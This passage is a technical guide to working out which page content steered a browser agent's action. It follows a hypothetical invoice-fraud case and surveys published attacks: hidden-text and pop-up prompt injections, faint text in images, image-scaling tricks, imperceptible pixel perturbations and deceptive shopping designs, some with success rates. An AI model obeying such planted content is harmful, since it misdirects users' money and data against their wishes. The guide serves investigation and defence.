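# Reconstructing which web or screen content influenced a browser agent's decision

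## How a browser agent reads a page, and what it means for content to influence an action

In a browser agent, a language model reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes two examples: Perplexity's Comet browser, announced in July 2025, and the Agent Mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which followed that October. People use such agents to fill in forms, book travel and make purchases. The agent takes in text and images from sites its user does not control, and some of that content changes what it does. When an agent does something harmful, an investigator has to find which page content steered it, if any did. The evidence is whatever screenshots, saved page structure, model input and written reasoning survive from the session, along with the results of rerunning the model on altered input.

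In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the March invoice from a printing company. The agent also has a standing instruction from her firm to treat a supplier's own portal as the authority on bank details. At step 1, it reads the invoice, which gives an amount of €2,480 and an account ending in 4471. At step 2, it reads the printer's portal, finds a notice with new bank details, and writes an account number ending in 9032 in its notes. It opens the bank's payment page at step 3, fills in the form at step 4, and confirms at step 5. The money is lost because a stranger posted the notice and the printer had not changed banks.

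### One step, from page load to click

A step is one round of capturing the page, choosing an action and performing it. It starts with a loaded page. The site's server sends HTML, the browser runs the scripts that come with it, and those scripts often fetch more content, such as advertisements, a chat widget or a cookie dialogue. The browser builds all this into the DOM (document object model), a live tree of the page's elements, including those it does not display.

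The harness, which is the software around the model, then captures the page in one or more forms and combines the capture with the user's task and some record of earlier steps. The result is the model input, the exact text and images that the harness sends to the model at that step, after any cropping, resizing, filtering or summarising. The model writes some reasoning and an action. The harness turns the action into a click or keystrokes, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in a session.

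Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, describe the cycle formally. At time *t*, the web environment is in state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which in their tests is a screenshot plus a simplified text version of the page, and the model picks an action *a*ₜ from a fixed list of browser commands. The environment then moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is a deterministic rule. The model acts only on *o*ₜ, so a page can contain content that cannot influence the decision. The deterministic rule is a simplification for testing. On a live site, a dialogue box can open while the model is still generating its answer, and the click then lands on a page that the model never received.

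Where the harness runs also affects what an investigator can recover later. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an extension inside the user's own browser, which has access to the user's tabs and logged-in sessions, from a fresh browser on the user's machine and from an isolated browser on a remote server. A page that the agent read while logged in as the user may look different, or may not load at all, when someone else opens it a week later.

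### Three channels, one form field

A page reaches the model through three main channels. A screenshot shows the part of the page currently in view. DOM text is the page's markup, or words that the harness extracts from it. The accessibility tree is a simplified list of roles, labels and states that the browser makes for screen readers, and many harnesses pass it to agents.

The box for the account number on the bank's payment page will do as an example. In the DOM it could look like this:

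```html
<div class="row err">
  <label for="acct">Account number</label>
  <input id="acct" type="text" required aria-describedby="hint">
  <span id="hint" class="sr-only">Ten digits, no spaces</span>
</div>
```

The accessibility tree reduces it to a line:

```
ref=12 textbox "Account number" description="Ten digits, no spaces" required
```

In the screenshot the same field is an empty white rectangle with a red border and the words "Account number" above it.

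None of these is a full copy of another. The hint about ten digits is in the DOM and the tree, but the page's stylesheet moves anything of the class `sr-only` out of sight, so neither a person looking at the screen nor an agent working from the screenshot can see it. This hidden element is harmless and is meant for blind users. The stylesheet also adds the red border, through the class `err`, but the tree has no entry for it, so an agent working from the tree does not learn that the field is in an error state.

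Agents use the tree mainly because it is shorter than the HTML. Vardanyan, who founded a company that builds such an agent, gives the example of a text box in an online form that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. Each line of the tree has a reference number, and the model acts on an element by giving its number. With an unmarked screenshot, the model has to give pixel coordinates instead, and it often misses small targets such as the cells of a date picker. Some harnesses therefore draw numbered boxes on the screenshot before passing it to the model, so the image the model receives differs from what was on the screen.

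Each channel has gaps. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface onto a canvas, a bitmap without separate elements, so the DOM and the tree do not list what a user sees there. Many real pages have unlabelled buttons, which the tree either leaves out or lists with nothing to identify them. If the tree omits stacking order, it does not distinguish buttons underneath an open dialogue from buttons in the dialogue. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent that reads only the DOM can miss what is inside an image.

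The channel therefore limits what can influence an agent. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, built a copy of an Austrian news site, filled it with banners, videos, cookie dialogues and paywalls, and sent agents through it. The agents ignored purely visual calls to action. They clicked a banner only if it also had a button overlay or an off-screen text label that no human visitor would notice. The study appeared in July 2025, and a current model might well read the image in a banner, but it still could not react to a banner that its harness left out of the input.

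### Planted instructions, and pages that steer without them

Prompt injection is text or imagery in outside content that a model treats as an instruction. The model receives the user's task and the page's text in the same input and does not reliably tell them apart. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of poisoned web pages for testing detectors. They placed injections either in hidden page elements, such as HTML comments and data attributes, or in visible text rewritten to match the page's theme. *ANGLER* (2026) adds distinctions by form, including an ordinary post or message, a pop-up that covers the page, and a notice or banner beside the task.

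Each form leaves a different trace. An HTML comment never appears in a screenshot, while a pop-up that covers half the page should appear in any screenshot taken while it is open. A rewritten product review appears in every channel that carries the page's text and looks like any other review. Zhang and colleagues also put harmless elements that resemble attacks into all their pages, both poisoned and clean, so that a detector could not succeed by matching surface patterns. An investigator has the same difficulty, so text that looks like an instruction is only a lead until other evidence connects it to the action.

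A page can also steer an agent without giving it an instruction. *Harness Matters* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from deceptive design, which works through layout and the order of interaction. Shi and colleagues tested seven such patterns from online shopping on 45 tasks, including pop-ups, banners, a link with an altered destination, unrequested items in the cart, and a checkout total higher than the sum of its components. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, resisted pop-ups and banners well. It consistently failed to detect the altered link and the wrong total, even when the system prompt included an instruction to check the total before paying. A purchase at the wrong total still counts as a completed task, so a successful session is not evidence that the page had no influence on the agent.

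Much of what influences agents is ordinary interface clutter. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on everyday web and mobile tasks, with and without 42 kinds of interface noise such as pop-ups, slow rendering, incoming calls and inconsistent labels. Some kinds, though, copy known deceptive designs, such as a fake search bar. Most of the frameworks ran on GPT-5.5 and one ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the results concern fairly recent models. All seven completed fewer tasks under noise, and the share of the Claude framework's sessions free of unsafe actions or consequences fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Even when the clean and noisy sessions both succeeded, their action sequences differed by an average edit distance of 0.81, where 1 means as many edits as the clean session had steps. Part of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs.

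Visual styling alone can change which item an agent clicks. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed how one item was presented, but not its wording. They ran each version 50 times. OpenAI's computer-using agent clicked the unaltered item in 36% of runs, the same item on an orange background in 50%, and the same item in a sidebar in under 6%. The other three models tested were small open ones, and all four are now old, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current products. The experiment is still relevant to investigations because the words on the page were the same in every version, so searching the page text could not have revealed why the click rates differed.

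Badges and position work in a similar way. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a "sponsored" tag made a shopping agent less likely to choose a product, while an "overall pick" tag made it much more likely, with a regression coefficient of 2.18 in the September 2025 run. When the researchers told the agent to ignore position and put price first, the "overall pick" coefficient dropped to 0.29. A badge's effect therefore depends on the rest of the input, including the user's own words. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes such nudges as "not designed to attack an agent, but to influence it", so a search for the cause of an action will miss them if it looks only for attacks.

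### Served, delivered, used

Three separate facts link a piece of content to an action: the site sent the content (served), the model received it (delivered), and it affected the action (used). People often prove the first and assume the other two.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions. It tests agents on records that change mid-task and logs the two kinds of event separately. It distinguishes serving a page, delivering an observation and the agent's comprehension, and holds that an audit can establish only the first two. Comprehension is the wrong third category for attribution, though, because a model can register something without acting differently. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent mentioned the sidebar item in its written reasoning in 45% of runs but clicked it in 5.5%. Content can also affect an action without being comprehended,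 as when an orange background, which has no meaning to comprehend, changes what an agent clicks.

In the payment case, a saved copy of the portal page from that morning would prove that the site served the false notice. But if the harness sent only the visible part of the page and the notice was further down, the model never received it and the number 9032 came from somewhere else. If the notice was in the model input at step 2, the model received it but may not have used it, since the agent might have picked up the same number earlier.

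Page content can also reach the model indirectly, through the agent's own notes. Harnesses shorten old material to save space, so by step 5 the portal page may no longer be in the model input, leaving only a line the agent wrote in its notes at step 2. Someone who searches the step 5 input for the notice would then find nothing and could wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

Content can even change an outcome without passing through the model. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the altered link appeared only in the accessibility tree, not in the screenshot. An agent working from screenshots alone would choose the same click with or without the alteration, but the altered address would send it to a different site and cause the harm. A pop-up that opens under the pointer after the screenshot is taken can likewise change what a click does without affecting the model's decision. An investigator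 has to distinguish the action the model chose from the event the harness produced in the browser.

### The but-for test and where it fails

To show that the agent used the content, an investigator needs to test its effect. The obvious test, also used in negligence law, is whether the action would have occurred without it. When a person acted, the answer is always a guess. But an investigator who kept a language model's input can run a removal test, which means taking the content out, running the model again and seeing whether the action changes.

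Models sample their output, so the same input can lead to different actions, and the question becomes one of probability. Write *x* for the stored model input, *c* for the piece of content and *a* for the action on record. The effect of *c* is then

P(*a* | *x*) − P(*a* | *x* without *c*).

If the agent writes down the false account number in 95 of 100 runs with the notice and in 2 of 100 without it, the notice caused the increase. A small gap would be weak evidence of influence, because chance alone can produce one.

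The test fails in two realistic situations. In the first, two causes are present together and each is sufficient on its own. Suppose the stranger posted the false details twice, once as a notice and once as a message in the portal's inbox, and both texts are in the model input at step 2. If the investigator removes either text alone, the agent takes the number from the other and the count is 94. The test therefore shows no influence from either text, even though the count falls to 2 when the investigator removes both.

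In the second situation, one cause preempts another. Here there is only the notice, but the stranger has also changed the bank's saved entry for the printer so that it too leads to account 9032. An agent with no new details from the portal would have picked the saved entry at step 4. This agent instead typed in the number from its notes and never used the saved entry. If the notice were removed and the session run to the end, the money would still go to 9032. The but-for test therefore doesn't count the notice as a cause, even though the agent got the number it typed from the notice.

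The counts from the two situations can be identical: 95 with everything in place, about 94 with either item gone, and 2 with both gone. Removing more of the suspected items won't distinguish the two situations. The trajectory will, because it contains the line in the agent's notes at step 2 and no event in which the agent opened the saved entry. Describing the action more narrowly also helps. Removing the notice leaves "the agent paid account 9032" true but makes "the agent typed 9032 from its notes" false, so a removal test on the second description gives the right answer. Because the result can depend on how the investigator words the action, the investigator should settle the wording before anyone runs the test.

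### Several questions about one payment

Even a flawless removal test would identify too many causes. The agent would not have made a payment without the bookkeeper's request, and it might have used the account number on the invoice without the firm's rule about portals. The request and the rule therefore pass the but-for test as clearly as the notice does. Which of these causes are relevant depends on the question being investigated.

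In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) make attribution depend on the auditor's question, so the same action with the same history can be traced to different content. In their example, an airline's customer-service agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks what justified the cancellation, the answer is the airline's policy together with the customer's confirmation, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, it is the customer's original request.

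Attribution here means naming the earlier content that an action depended on. The source is the item in the agent's history where the relevant basis for the action first became operative. Later items that carry, transform or apply that basis are intermediate evidence, and together they form the attribution chain.

| Question | Source | What carried it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent make a payment at all? | The bookkeeper's request | The opening of the bank's payment page at step 3 |
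| Why did it prefer the portal's details to the invoice's? | The firm's standing instruction | The agent's choice of which number to note at step 2 |
| Where did the account number come from? | The notice on the portal | The agent's note at step 2, then the form at step 4 |
| Where did the amount come from? | The invoice, at step 1 | The form at step 4 |

An investigator who asks only "what caused this?" could correctly name any of the four sources. The fraud is in the third row, and the investigator can find it by asking about one value in the action, the account number, rather than the action as a whole.

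Copies are easy to mistake for the source. In one session that Liu and colleagues describe, a shop's agent looked up a ZIP code at step 12, used it in one update at step 17, and used it again in the update under audit. Their method identified step 17 as the source instead of step 12. The equivalent mistake in the payment case is to trace the number only as far as the agent's note and conclude that the model invented it.

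Researchers disagree about how many sources an action may have. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) require every action to have exactly one primary component, the root cause, along with an ordered chain of further components where one exists. They argue that a flat list of causes would mix the item that most directly determined the behaviour with items that merely passed information along, and that annotators would agree less often. These are good reasons when building a test set, but they carry less weight in an investigation. If the notice and the inbox message are both on the page and either would have been enough to cause the action, the rule forces the investigator to pick one, and the written finding is then more definite than the facts justify. Liu and colleagues' definition allows several sources, although each test question they built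 from it has only one.

### Influence and blame

Saying that content influenced an action does not assign fault. Liu and colleagues state that their chains describe evidence in the visible history and do not assign responsibility to individuals. The chains also do not show what happened inside the model.

The bookkeeper's request influenced the payment more than anything else did, but she did nothing wrong. The firm's rule about portals also influenced it, and whether that rule was careless depends on what the firm knew about its suppliers' websites. A missing check can also be to blame, but a removal test can't find it because it left no content to remove. For example, the bank may never have compared the account holder's name with the payee's, or the agent's maker may have let the agent send €2,480 without asking anyone.

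The same chain can occur without an attack. Suppose 9032 was the printer's own former account, and the portal still listed it because someone forgot to update the page. The agent reads the portal at step 2, writes the number down, types it in at step 4 and confirms at step 5. Every record of the session could look the same as in the fraud.

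## What screenshots show and where they mislead

Investigators tend to open the screenshots first, since anyone can read them without special tools. In the payment case, the image from step 2 would show the printer's portal as the browser displayed it for that login on that morning. It would show that the notice was on the page, how large it was, what was next to it and whether a cookie dialogue covered half of it.

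Screenshots are most useful for showing layout. The orange background in the experiment by Yu and colleagues is obvious in an image, while in the page's code it is one style rule among many. Screenshots also work well for planted text that is visible on the page. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an AI browser, Fellou, that sent a site's visible text to its model as soon as a user asked it to open the site. Instructions in that text could override the user's request. An investigator could read the whole instruction in a screenshot of such a page.

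A screenshot gives a fair idea of what a person would have seen in the same window at the same zoom and scroll position. It is much weaker evidence of what the model received.

### Visual replay as proof

Some vendors make stronger claims for screen capture. In *How to Detect Prompt Injection in AI Browser Agents Using Visual Replay*, a post that promotes a screen-capture service, Custodia-Admin describes a typical action log of a bank transfer. The log lists the address the agent opened, the buttons it clicked, the amount, the recipient and the status "completed". Because it has no page content, a transfer the user wanted and one redirected by a planted instruction produce the same kind of entry. Custodia-Admin argues that a video of the session gives "pixel-perfect proof of what the agent encountered".

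The criticism of action logs is correct, and a video would often solve the problem. If the false notice is in the frame just before the agent writes down the number 9032, the investigator can find a good lead in minutes. But the post's example doesn't support calling the video "proof". Its sample timeline has hidden text appearing in frame 8, but a video can't show text that the browser doesn't draw. The sample code also calls the recording function only after the agent has finished, and passes it the list of actions. If the service makes the video by repeating those actions, it records a second visit to the site, when the page may be different. Even a live recording captures only the screen, which may differ from the input the model acted on.

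### Text that the browser never drew

Some pages in Zhang and colleagues' *BrowseSafe* contain instructions in hidden form fields or link URLs, so they can look ordinary in a screenshot. A saved DOM will contain the text, but only the stored model input can show whether the model received it.

Text that doesn't appear in a screenshot can still affect what an agent clicks. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents that received an annotated screenshot together with the accessibility tree. Each pop-up had alt text, a written description attached to an image, which was in the tree but not the screenshot. Emptying the alt text reduced how often agents clicked the pop-up in steps where it was present. The rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% for a GPT-4 Turbo agent on desktop tasks, and from 62.1% to 42.9% for a GPT-4o agent on web tasks. The pop-up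 looked the same in both conditions, so an investigator comparing screenshots would have found nothing to explain a gap of about 20 percentage points. The models are old and the test sets were small (50 and 72 tasks), but the rate fell in both.

A screenshot also doesn't show where a button leads. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 test pages with pop-ups that look like routine sign-in or permission requests. The harmful address behind each button is only in the HTML. They used page addresses, the agent's actions and the web server's request logs to determine what happened in each run. An investigator needs the same records because the pop-up looks routine in a screenshot too.

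### Text too faint for a person

Perplexity's Comet browser let users take a screenshot of a site and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, hid instructions in images as faint light blue text on a yellow background, so a person would see a yellow area. Comet passed the words to its model without separating them from the user's question, so they could make the model misuse the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

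They suspected that Comet ran text recognition on the image before calling the model, but could not confirm this because Comet is not open source. If the harness extracted the words, they are in the model input as ordinary text and a search will find them. If the model read them from the pixels, the input contains them only as part of the image. The DOM won't contain them either when they are part of a picture file.

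The report describes a demonstration and gives no success rate, so it shows that a browser agent can act on text its user cannot see, but not how often this happens. Perplexity has also had a year to change the product.

Investigators can still find faint text in a screenshot, but only if the archive keeps the image intact. PNG preserves every pixel, while JPEG compression discards small differences in colour. If the harness sends the model a PNG but archives a JPEG to save space, the archived copy may have lost the words that the model read.

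### Content outside the captured area

A page capture usually covers the viewport, the part of the page inside the browser window. Suppose the window is 800 pixels high, the agent has not scrolled, and the false notice begins 1,450 pixels down the portal page. The screenshot from step 2 will not show the notice. If the harness also sent the text of the whole page, the model still received the notice, and an investigator who has only the screenshot would rule out the true source.

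A full-page capture can lead an investigator to conclude that the agent saw a notice because it appears in the archived image, even though a model working from viewport screenshots never received it. Some tools also scroll through the page to make the capture. Many sites load more content on scrolling, so the image can include items that did not exist in the agent's session.

Arithmetic can settle this if the harness logged the positions. Let *s* be the scroll position, *H* the height of the window, *y* the top of an element measured from the top of the page, and *h* the element's height. At least part of the element is inside the window when

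*y* < *s* + *H* and *y* + *h* > *s*.

With *s* = 0, the notice fails the first condition because 1,450 is more than 800. If the agent had scrolled down by 700 pixels, the window would have ended at 1,500 and included the top 50 pixels of the notice. That might be enough to show its heading but not the account number. The calculation only covers vertical position, so an element can pass and still be hidden underneath a dialogue box or inside a panel with its own scroll bar.

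The browser or the operating system, rather than the page, draws permission requests, alert boxes and file pickers. Screenshots taken through the browser's page-capture function leave them out, but an agent that works from images of the whole desktop receives them. The investigator therefore needs to know how the harness took its screenshots. If the agent was confined to the page, the investigator can look for missing dialogues in the browser's event log.

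### The archived image and the model's copy

Besides drawing numbered boxes on a screenshot, a harness may resize it before the model gets it. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, describe agents that control a whole computer, in which a screen parser, a program that finds text and clickable elements in an image, produces the layer of boxes. For most such agents, the harness then resizes the combined image to dimensions that the model accepts. If *s* is the screenshot and *b* the layer of boxes, the model receives

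*q*(*l*(*s*, *b*)),

where *l* combines the two layers and *q* resizes the result. An archive that stores *s* has kept a different picture.

The difference can be large enough to hide an entire instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once an AI service shrinks them. The images worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the agent product Genspark. In a demonstration on Gemini's command-line tool, the model sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address through a connected service set to approve every request automatically. The command-line tool showed no preview of the image. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, so users who checked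 it didn't see the version the model received.

Software shrinks an image by calculating each new pixel from several old ones. The bicubic method uses 16 neighbouring pixels and gives them unequal weights, so the small copy differs from the large one in more than sharpness. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, and Trail of Bits had to send each service test patterns to find out which version it used. An investigator who shrinks an archived screenshot in ordinary photo software may therefore get a different image from the one the model received.

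These tests used images that a person uploaded. On a web page, the browser first scales the attacker's image to fit the layout, and the image's exact position in the screenshot depends on the window and how far the page is scrolled, so the technique is probably harder to use against a browser agent.

Resizing can also make text illegible. If the harness reduces a screenshot from 2,560 pixels wide to 1,280, letters 12 pixels high become 6 pixels high. Suppose the portal's footer warned, in small print, that the printer never announces new bank details online. An investigator who can read the warning in the archived image may conclude that the agent ignored it, when the warning was illegible in the resized image the model received.

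Trail of Bits recommends that services avoid downscaling and limit upload size, or else always show users the image the model will receive. That preview would also be the right image to archive.

### Alterations that nobody can see

Aichberger and colleagues changed pictures so slightly that they still looked normal to a person, yet a model given a screenshot containing one wrote a specific harmful program. They let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by only a small amount. The altered picture was either a desktop background or an image in a social media post, and it took up about a seventh of the screenshot. One program opened a pornographic website, and the other filled up the computer's memory.

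A picture made for a single task and screenshot always worked on that combination but never on a different screenshot. Pictures made for many screens also worked on tasks and layouts that weren't used to make them. They succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next word, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled its output at the standard setting. Changing the screen parser lowered the success rates to between 24% and 98%, depending on the picture and the sampling. A picture made for three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision model at once worked on all three but failed on a fourth version that wasn't used to make it.

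Such an image contains no words, so brightening the display or running text recognition won't reveal an instruction. The first clue is likely to be in the agent's output, as an elaborate action that can't be traced to readable content on any page. An investigator could then test the suspicion by re-running the step with the suspect region of the image masked, but only with the same model and an exact copy of the image. Aichberger and colleagues note that recompression, cropping and blurring could partly suppress the effect, so an investigator who re-runs the step from a compressed archive might see no effect and wrongly rule out the image.

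The technique needed access to the model's internal parameters, which outsiders have only for open models, and it did not transfer to an unseen version of the same model family. This possibility is therefore worth testing for when a browser agent is built on a published open model, but it is unlikely when the agent uses a closed commercial one, and an investigator should rule out ordinary explanations first in that case.

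### A page that changed before the click

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the delay between capture and click with the Forbes home page. The page loads, and the agent picks a spot to click to continue reading. An advertisement then loads over part of that spot, and the click opens the advertiser's site.

The investigator in such a case has a screenshot of a news page and, one step later, a screenshot of an advertiser's site. Neither shows the overlay. The model had decided to click on something else and never received an image of the advertisement, but the screenshots make it look as though the agent chose the advertisement.

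Jiang and colleagues define the problem in terms of what an action refers to. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the harness captures it and *s*₂ the state when the click arrives. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action goes astray when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. After the screenshot was taken, some pages moved or covered elements, some updated a price or stock level, and some let a login code or CAPTCHA expire. Every agent failed on at least one of these kinds of change, and most failed on all of them. Agents that click at screen coordinates failed when elements moved. Agents that select an element by its reference in the page often still hit the right one, or got an error if it was gone.

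Selecting an element by reference did not help when a value on the page changed. In one test, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 at capture and $700 by the time the agent clicks, and the "buy" button is the same element throughout. An investigator with only the later image would say the agent broke the user's limit, but might see nothing wrong if the earlier image were the only one available.

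Timestamping both the capture and the click would at least show how long the page had to change. Recording which element received the click would show more. Jiang and colleagues go further and log the changes, using two built-in browser functions. MutationObserver reports elements that appear or disappear, altered text and changes to selected attributes, and ResizeObserver reports elements that change size. If either one reports anything between capture and click, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

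The design is meant for prevention and clears the log after cancelling an action, so an investigator would need a version that keeps the log. The log would also have gaps. ResizeObserver does not report an element that moves without changing size, as a sliding banner may do. The monitoring covers embedded frames only when they come from the page's own site, and many advertisements come from other sites.

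### A conspicuous pop-up that the agent ignored

The 2024 experiments by Zhang, Yu and Yang are the best-known evidence that pop-ups steer agents, but they also give the best reason to be cautious about attributing an agent's action to a large pop-up in the screenshot before it. The researchers tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks. They added a pop-up to the agent's input at every step where the screen had room for one. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of those steps, with rates from 62.1% to 100% across models and settings.

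The next part of the study changed what the pop-up contained, using GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the web tasks.

| Content of the pop-up | Desktop tasks, screenshot only | Desktop tasks, annotated screenshot and tree | Web tasks, annotated screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that restates the user's task | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| A fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
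| A guess at the user's task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Nothing (a blank box) | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The agents almost never clicked the blank box, although it was the same kind of pop-up on the same tasks, so being conspicuous was not enough to draw clicks. One agent clicked the virus alert in nine steps out of ten, and another in about one step out of a hundred. An investigator can't infer influence from a pop-up's size, or even from its alarming words, without knowing which agent received it and in what form.

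Agents tended to ignore the pop-ups when their next step was obvious. This happened mostly when they believed the task was finished or impossible, when the answer to the user's question was already elsewhere on the page, or when the user had named a familiar tool such as the command line.

An agent can also ignore a pop-up for several steps and then click it. Zhang, Yu and Yang added a warning about pop-ups to the agent's instructions at every step. With this warning, the GPT-4 Turbo agent clicked a reworded pop-up in only 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. Screenshots of the agent working undisturbed at steps 3 and 4 therefore don't show that a pop-up had no influence at step 5.

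A click on a pop-up doesn't always show that its message influenced the agent, because agents, like people, also click pop-ups to close them. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* counts any click on the pop-up as a successful attack. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each pop-up has one button that accepts its message and another that rejects it. Both buttons close the pop-up, but only a click on the accepting button counts as a successful attack. An investigator should compare the click's coordinates with each button's position before calling the click a response to the message.

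The 2024 researchers also put their pop-ups into the agent's input rather than into the page, and *AgentHijack* (2026) similarly draws the pop-up onto the captured image. A video of the actual screen during such a test would show no pop-up.

Later results are mixed. *SecureWebArena* (2025) reports pop-up vulnerability scores of 76.67% to 100% across several classes of model. GPT-5.1, released around the same time, resisted pop-ups well in the shopping tests by Shi and colleagues. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues adapted their pop-ups to each defence they tested, agents completed the harmful action in about 92% of cases on average. The studies used different models and pop-ups and counted success differently, so none of their rates can be used as the probability that a pop-up in a particular screenshot affected a particular action. Better evidence comes from the session itself, such as a sudden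 departure from what the agent had been doing, or a change in the action when the investigator re-runs the step without the pop-up.

### Getting more out of an image

Image analysis should start from the original file, with all processing done on copies. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose that the harness log a hash of every screenshot, along with the regions a parser found in it, in a store the agent cannot modify. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file changes. A matching hash confirms that the archived image is the one the harness logged, but not that the model received it, unless the harness also logged a hash of the resized copy.

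Contrast enhancement can bring out faint text. The simplest method stretches the range of brightness values in an area so that it fills the whole scale:

*v*′ = 255 × (*v* − min) / (max − min).

If pale letters have the value 250 on a background of 255, the formula changes the letters to 0 and leaves the background at 255, so the text appears black on white. The formula usually does nothing to a whole page, because most pages already contain both black and white, so the investigator has to apply it to small areas one at a time. Looking at the red, green and blue channels separately also helps. Blue contributes little to how bright a colour looks to a person, so pale blue letters on yellow may be clear in the blue channel but almost invisible in the full image.

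Stretching the contrast also amplifies compression noise, and text-recognition software sometimes finds words in noise. Running the same procedure on a clean screenshot of the same site is a useful control. If "words" turn up there too, the method is producing them.

Text recognition is worth running at several sizes, including full size and the size the model received, and with more than one resizing method if nobody knows which one the harness used. Words that appear at only one size may indicate the kind of image that Trail of Bits made. Small print that disappears at the model's size may have been unreadable to the model too, although the model may read better or worse than the software. A closer test is to ask the same version of the model to transcribe the text in the image. This shows whether the model could read the words, but not whether it used them.

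The most informative comparison is between the archived image and the model's own copy, if the harness kept it. The investigator resizes the archived image to the copy's dimensions and subtracts the two pixel by pixel. Resizing normally leaves thin differences along the edges of letters. A solid block of difference needs an explanation, such as a numbered box, a masked area, or a pop-up that opened between the two captures. Differences that increase steadily towards one side suggest that the harness cropped or stretched the image.

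If the model's copy is missing, the investigator can try to rebuild it using the harness's crop, target dimensions, library version and compression level. If those settings are missing too, the screenshot shows what was on display but not what the model received. In the payment case, the agent wrote 9032 in its notes at step 2, so if no earlier input contained the number, the model almost certainly received it at that step. The archived image doesn't show whether the model read the number from the picture of the notice or from text that the portal's code supplied alongside it.

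## What the page's structure shows

A copy of the portal's structure, saved at step 2, would show whether its code contained text missing from the screenshot. Suppose the investigator searches the copy for 9032 and finds it twice, once in the notice visible in the screenshot and once in a block of text that isn't visible there. The investigator then needs to know whether a person could have seen that block and who put it on the page.

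### Five records of one page

People use "the HTML" for several different files. A full structural archive has five parts, and each has gaps.

| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML response | The server's first reply, with its comments and metadata | Whatever scripts add or change afterwards |
| Live DOM | Every element at the moment of capture, displayed or not | Which script made each element, and anything deleted earlier |
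| Accessibility tree | Roles, names and states | Scripts, hidden form fields, colours |
| Computed styles and positions | Each element's final colour, opacity, size and location | Words inside pictures |
| Frames | Separate documents embedded in the page, such as adverts and card forms | Any frame the capture tool couldn't open |

Comparing the raw response with the live DOM narrows down where a passage came from. If 9032 is in the raw response, the printer's server sent it with the page. If it is only in the live DOM, a script added it later. Scripts can also delete an element after the page loads, and a DOM saved after the deletion won't contain it.

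The accessibility tree leaves out only some hidden content. It normally drops an element that the page sets not to display, but it keeps text that a stylesheet has moved off the screen, like the bank's hint about ten digits. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that the tree also drops hidden form fields, although the browser submits them with the form. An agent working from the tree can therefore send a value it never received.

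A record of a page can easily omit its embedded frames, because the main page's DOM contains only a tag for each one. The harness in *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) compared the page before and after every click, but at first it checked only the main frame. When a click inside an embedded frame worked, the harness reported no change, and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. An investigator with only that main-frame record would also conclude that the click had failed.

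The page's structure can also explain puzzling screenshots. The open list of a standard dropdown menu, like a permission request or file picker, never appears in a page screenshot. In one of Han's tasks, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. In the screenshots, the clicks would appear to have no effect, but the DOM contains the menu and all its options.

### Testing whether an element was visible

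In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) used a program to list the visible elements on each screen of a simulated phone, so that an agent could practise on text before working from screenshots. The program drops any element that fails a fixed set of tests. An investigator can run the same tests on the block that contains the second 9032.

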